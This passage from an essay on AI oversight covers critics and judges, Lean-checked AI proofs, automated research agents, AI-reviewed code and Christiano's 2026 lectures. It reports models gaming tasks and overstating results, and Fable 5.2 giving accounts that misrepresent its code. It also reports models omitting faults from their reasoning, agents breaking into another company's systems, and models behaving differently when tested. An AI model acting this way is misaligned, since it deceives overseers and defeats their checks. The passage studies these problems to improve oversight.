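The filter may explain much of the difference between the studies. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on puzzles with known answers, so each round of the filtered chain had information that didn't come from the previous model. The mathematics chain had no such information after the first model. But the filter can't be the whole explanation, because the unfiltered chess chain also did slightly better than direct training, and Bao and colleagues note that Burns and colleagues had found the same in chess. The choice of task and the training method may also matter.

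If small steps are worthwhile because of corrections from outside the chain, developers need a source of corrections for tasks that nobody can grade. In iterated amplification, the person supplies some by deciding how to split questions and combine answers. Keeping old data may also help. Models that train repeatedly on their predecessors' output can drift away from the real data, and *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reports earlier findings that this drift stays limited if developers add new output to the old data without discarding any. A developer could similarly keep every decision the person has made. This would limit gradual drift, but it wouldn't correct a mistake the person had made consistently from the start.

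### A close overseer and a useful critic

Nested oversight calls for a small gap between overseer and agent, since an overseer that is nearly as capable can follow more of the agent's work. But the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggest that a critic gives the judge little help if it is no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. When the agent, critic and judge are nearly equal, the judge can follow the criticism but may not need it. A much more capable critic knows more that could help, but the judge has more trouble telling its real objections from its bluffs.

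In iterated amplification, the overseer's helpers are copies of the agent, so they are always as capable as the agent but more likely than any other model to share its mistakes.

Suppose a judge misses 30 of 100 flawed products, and a critic working alone also misses 30. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only nine. If the critic is a near-copy of the judge, they might both miss 27. The two critics are equally accurate, but the first could help the judge catch 21 more flawed products and the second only three. This assumes that the judge can confirm whatever the critic points out.

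A developer can also give the critic advantages other than greater general ability, such as more time, a chance to run the program, or access to records of how the agent worked. The judge could then confirm a specific fault that it couldn't have found itself. There is some evidence that arguments can also help a judge with weaker reasoning. Kenton and colleagues restricted the judge's reasoning and successfully trained an agent through debate. They caution that debate may work differently on tasks that involve value judgments or unclear standards of correctness than it does in mathematics.

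### How large the real gaps are

The Arena ratings that Engels and colleagues used give a rough idea of the gaps between successive models in early 2025.

| Earlier model | Later model | Difference | Expected share of votes for the later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro (1131) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (1271) | 140 | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (1271) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (1356) | 85 | 62% |
| Llama 3 70B (1207) | Llama 3.3 70B (1255) | 48 | 57% |

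Each of these steps is much smaller than 400 points, but five steps of 85 points come to 425, more than the gap at which Engels and colleagues estimate that three of their four chains would usually fail. The ratings also predate the large advances of the past year and a half, so they don't show how far apart today's successive models are.

A more basic problem with using Arena ratings for this purpose is that they measure which answers people prefer, so an agent trained for approval can raise its rating without doing better work. The ratings also combine many tasks, but the gap that matters to an overseer is the one on the work it has to judge. Two models with similar ratings could be far apart in programming or mathematics. Gaps can be uneven even within one model family. After training on correct answers, Bao and colleagues' models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 39.8%, 63.6%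 and 73.6% in mathematics, so the gap between the first two was more than twice the gap between the last two.

Models change gradually during training, so a developer can use smaller steps than the gaps between public releases by saving a version at any point and using it to oversee the next stage. The steps can be as small as the developer likes, but smaller steps have the drawback that the overseer resembles the agent more closely. To choose the size of a step, the developer could plant known flaws in the newer model's work and measure how many a person finds with the older model's help. The test would have to include flaws that the older model misses when it works alone, because those are the most likely to persist through every later step.

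## Observations from the real use of AI systems

In 2026 people had to accept or reject a great deal of AI work that they could not easily have produced themselves, including mathematical proofs, research papers and large amounts of code. These cases show what overseers rely on when they judge real work, but they can't show how often overseers are right, because nobody knows the correct verdict on most of the work and there is no record of the flaws that everyone missed. Also, no one compared similar overseers with and without an agent's arguments.

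### Proofs that a computer has checked

In February OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. Each problem needed a complete argument in a specialised field. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such arguments are correct without expert review.

By August, a version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model produced the arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and write the proofs in Lean. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs.

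Typing "sorry" in Lean makes it accept a step without proof. Quartz (2026) reports that the August files contain no such gaps. Obfuscated arguments fail in Lean because it rejects a faulty step however plausible the step looks to a person.

The proof checker Lean checks only the theorem that someone has written in its language. It would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes greater than 2. The flaw is easy to see there, but a research theorem can depend on dozens of definitions. If one of them is slightly too narrow, the theorem may apply to nothing, or be much easier to prove than the real problem. Specialists ran into this kind of difficulty with OpenAI's Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes proofs.

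Most of the 722 manuscripts are unlikely to get that much attention. If two specialists each spent a week on the definitions in every manuscript, the work would take almost 28 person-years. It may therefore be a long time before anyone confirms that some of the Lean proofs prove what their papers claim. A manuscript without a Lean proof needs the same expert review as the First Proof attempts did.

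Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or important. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in the theory of quantum computing. Lean accepted the final version, but Clark points out that people still have to make sense of such results. A mathematician has to do that work before deciding what to build on the result, though a developer who only wants to reward correct proofs can skip it.

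OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of the August problems. Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. That omission doesn't make the Lean proofs less reliable, because discarding failures can't make Lean accept a false theorem. But if people had read a thousand attempts and kept the ten most convincing, they might have kept the ones whose errors they were least able to notice. The published successes are therefore poor evidence of how reliable the same model would be on work that no computer can check.

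### Research with a score and research without one

In April Anthropic reported on its Automated Alignment Researchers, AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They recovered 0.97 of the performance gap, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes this as a task with automatic scoring, because the experimenters could measure the trained model's performance. They could therefore see that a method scored well without understanding it.

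The agents also tried to game the task, and the improvement did not carry over when Anthropic tried it at production scale. The score was a reliable measure of something narrower than what Anthropic cared about, so it took another test to find out whether the improvement would hold at scale. Researchers could use cases like this to test how much arguments help a judge. Before the large-scale test, they could show critics several high-scoring methods and ask which would carry over. If the critics answered correctly and could convince a judge who knew less than they did, their arguments would be providing information that the score did not provide.

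Most research questions have no set way to score an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two such questions, each the central question of an unpublished paper. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and web access. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

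The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways when run on one of the questions.

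The researchers could judge these papers because they had spent months on the same questions. They were better than the agents at this work, so this case doesn't test whether a weaker overseer can judge a stronger agent. The AI reviewers are more relevant. The agents had instructions to send their drafts for AI review, and in dozens of rounds the reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews also raised many of the faults that the researchers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

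A non-expert reading those reviews would have reached the same verdict as the authors. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The test would also need to include the authors' own papers to show whether the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad.

Kirgis and colleagues also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They acknowledge both biases but consider the papers clearly poor. They chose this design partly because blind peer review is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

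An AI developer can exploit that inconsistency by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a one-in-four chance of being accepted, at least one of ten submissions will be accepted 94% of the time.

Reviewers have also relied on signs of quality that AI systems can now produce easily. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and long descriptions as a sign of careful method. He proposes that they now mostly ignore the writing. He may overestimate how well models write papers, since the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study found both texts dense and unclear. But an agent trained to please reviewers would presumably improve its prose long before its judgment about experiments, because prose is easier for a reviewer to assess.

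### Software that arrives faster than people can read it

Programmers usually submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. By then the company had roughly reached the target and was labelling about 90% of changes as written by AI.

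The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those percentages to the growth gives these approximate numbers for every 100 changes in early 2025:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
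|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they had not stopped reading. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. AI reviewers took on the extra reviewing, looking at about 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%.

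Most of these overseers wrote code for a living, so they had the skills to judge the work. But they were short of time, and the company responded by dropping part of the human check.

Code quality did not obviously drop. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code collection than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or the human reviewers may never have caught many. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. The researchers can't separate these explanations, and they caution that both measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so they conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

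Reversals are an especially weak measure of the hidden extra functions that worry Yudkowsky, because people reverse a change only after noticing a fault in it. The company could have learned more by picking 200 unreviewed changes at random and paying experienced engineers to spend a day examining each one.

When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have examined them more closely. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, these changes got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance, but they didn't need more rounds of revision. This is only a correlation, because the AI-written changes may have been harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The company also didn't limit its engineers' AI budgets and had many new codebases, where AI helped most, so companies less enthusiastic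 about AI may not see as large a shift away from human review.

### Explanations that may not match the work

An overseer with no time to read an agent's work can read the agent's description of it much more quickly, but the description may be wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an example that a LessWrong user found in November while testing Anthropic's Fable 5.2 model on tasks that tempt models to cheat. Automatic graders had marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's own accounts made it seem that the graders had bugs. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The numbers in the model's accounts differed from those in its code, and the difference changed what the code did.

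These findings are tentative and come from a few days' work. The model's account temporarily persuaded a person to distrust a correct verdict. The person corrected the mistake by comparing the account with the code, which an overseer can do only when the relevant part of the agent's work is short enough to check.

Training can encourage this kind of mismatch. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that reinforcement learning rewards models for not pointing out faults in their own work, since an evaluator would penalise them for the faults. The article also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes failed to mention a glaring problem but identified it immediately when a user asked. An overseer who knows what to ask about can sometimes uncover such problems by asking directly.

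Yudkowsky suggests a deeper reason in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* (2026), where he argues that the part of a model that talks to the user doesn't seem to control the part that writes the code. He compares the talking part to an ambassador who sincerely promises peace because his government hasn't told him about its plans for war. If this is right, an agent's explanation could be sincere and still be a poor guide to its work. Yudkowsky bases the idea on his own observations of models and on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. He doesn't offer an experiment that isolates the two parts.

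A stated argument can also be true without being the agent's reason. Suppose an agent tries five datasets, keeps the one that gives the best result, and writes that it chose that dataset because other researchers commonly use it. An overseer who confirms that the dataset is commonly used, but doesn't know about the other four, will place too much confidence in the result.

A Lean proof is a complete argument, so it is valid no matter what the agent's reasons were or how it found the proof. But the agent's reasons matter a great deal in most research papers, because the overseer has to assume that the agent looked for contrary evidence and reported what it found.

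An overseer can look for an agent's reasons in the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, but a model can leave things out of this too. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had omitted key information it used to produce its answers. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. An overseer of such a model has to depend more on the finished work and on what critics can find in it.

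### Christiano's assessment in November 2026

Christiano returned to these problems in November in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He called the available fixes "promising but partial".

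One of those fixes is to have less capable models supervise more capable ones, as nested oversight requires. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano said nobody has yet shown that this works, or that monitoring models' written reasoning does. That is a weaker claim than saying these methods fail, but he has had eight years to see how research on iterated amplification and debate turned out.

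In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano predicted that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. He thought training on human feedback would "probably break down at some point".

In his second lecture, Christiano said that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considers machine learning messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but similar enough that this could happen. An important difference for an overseer is that machine learning has scores but no equivalent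 of Lean. Agents could improve a model's scores very quickly while people still had no reliable way to judge whether the model was safe.

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a system far more capable than they are. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. People would then have to judge whether that solution was sound without a score to rely on.

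Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. According to Transformer, he thinks researchers can begin with the easier task of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. The two views differ more about whether researchers could recognise that such a model deserved their trust than about today's systems.

Tests may not show how well an overseer can judge a model's real work. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. In one of peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. If agents can recognise planted flaws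 and staged temptations, an overseer could do very well in tests and much worse on real work.
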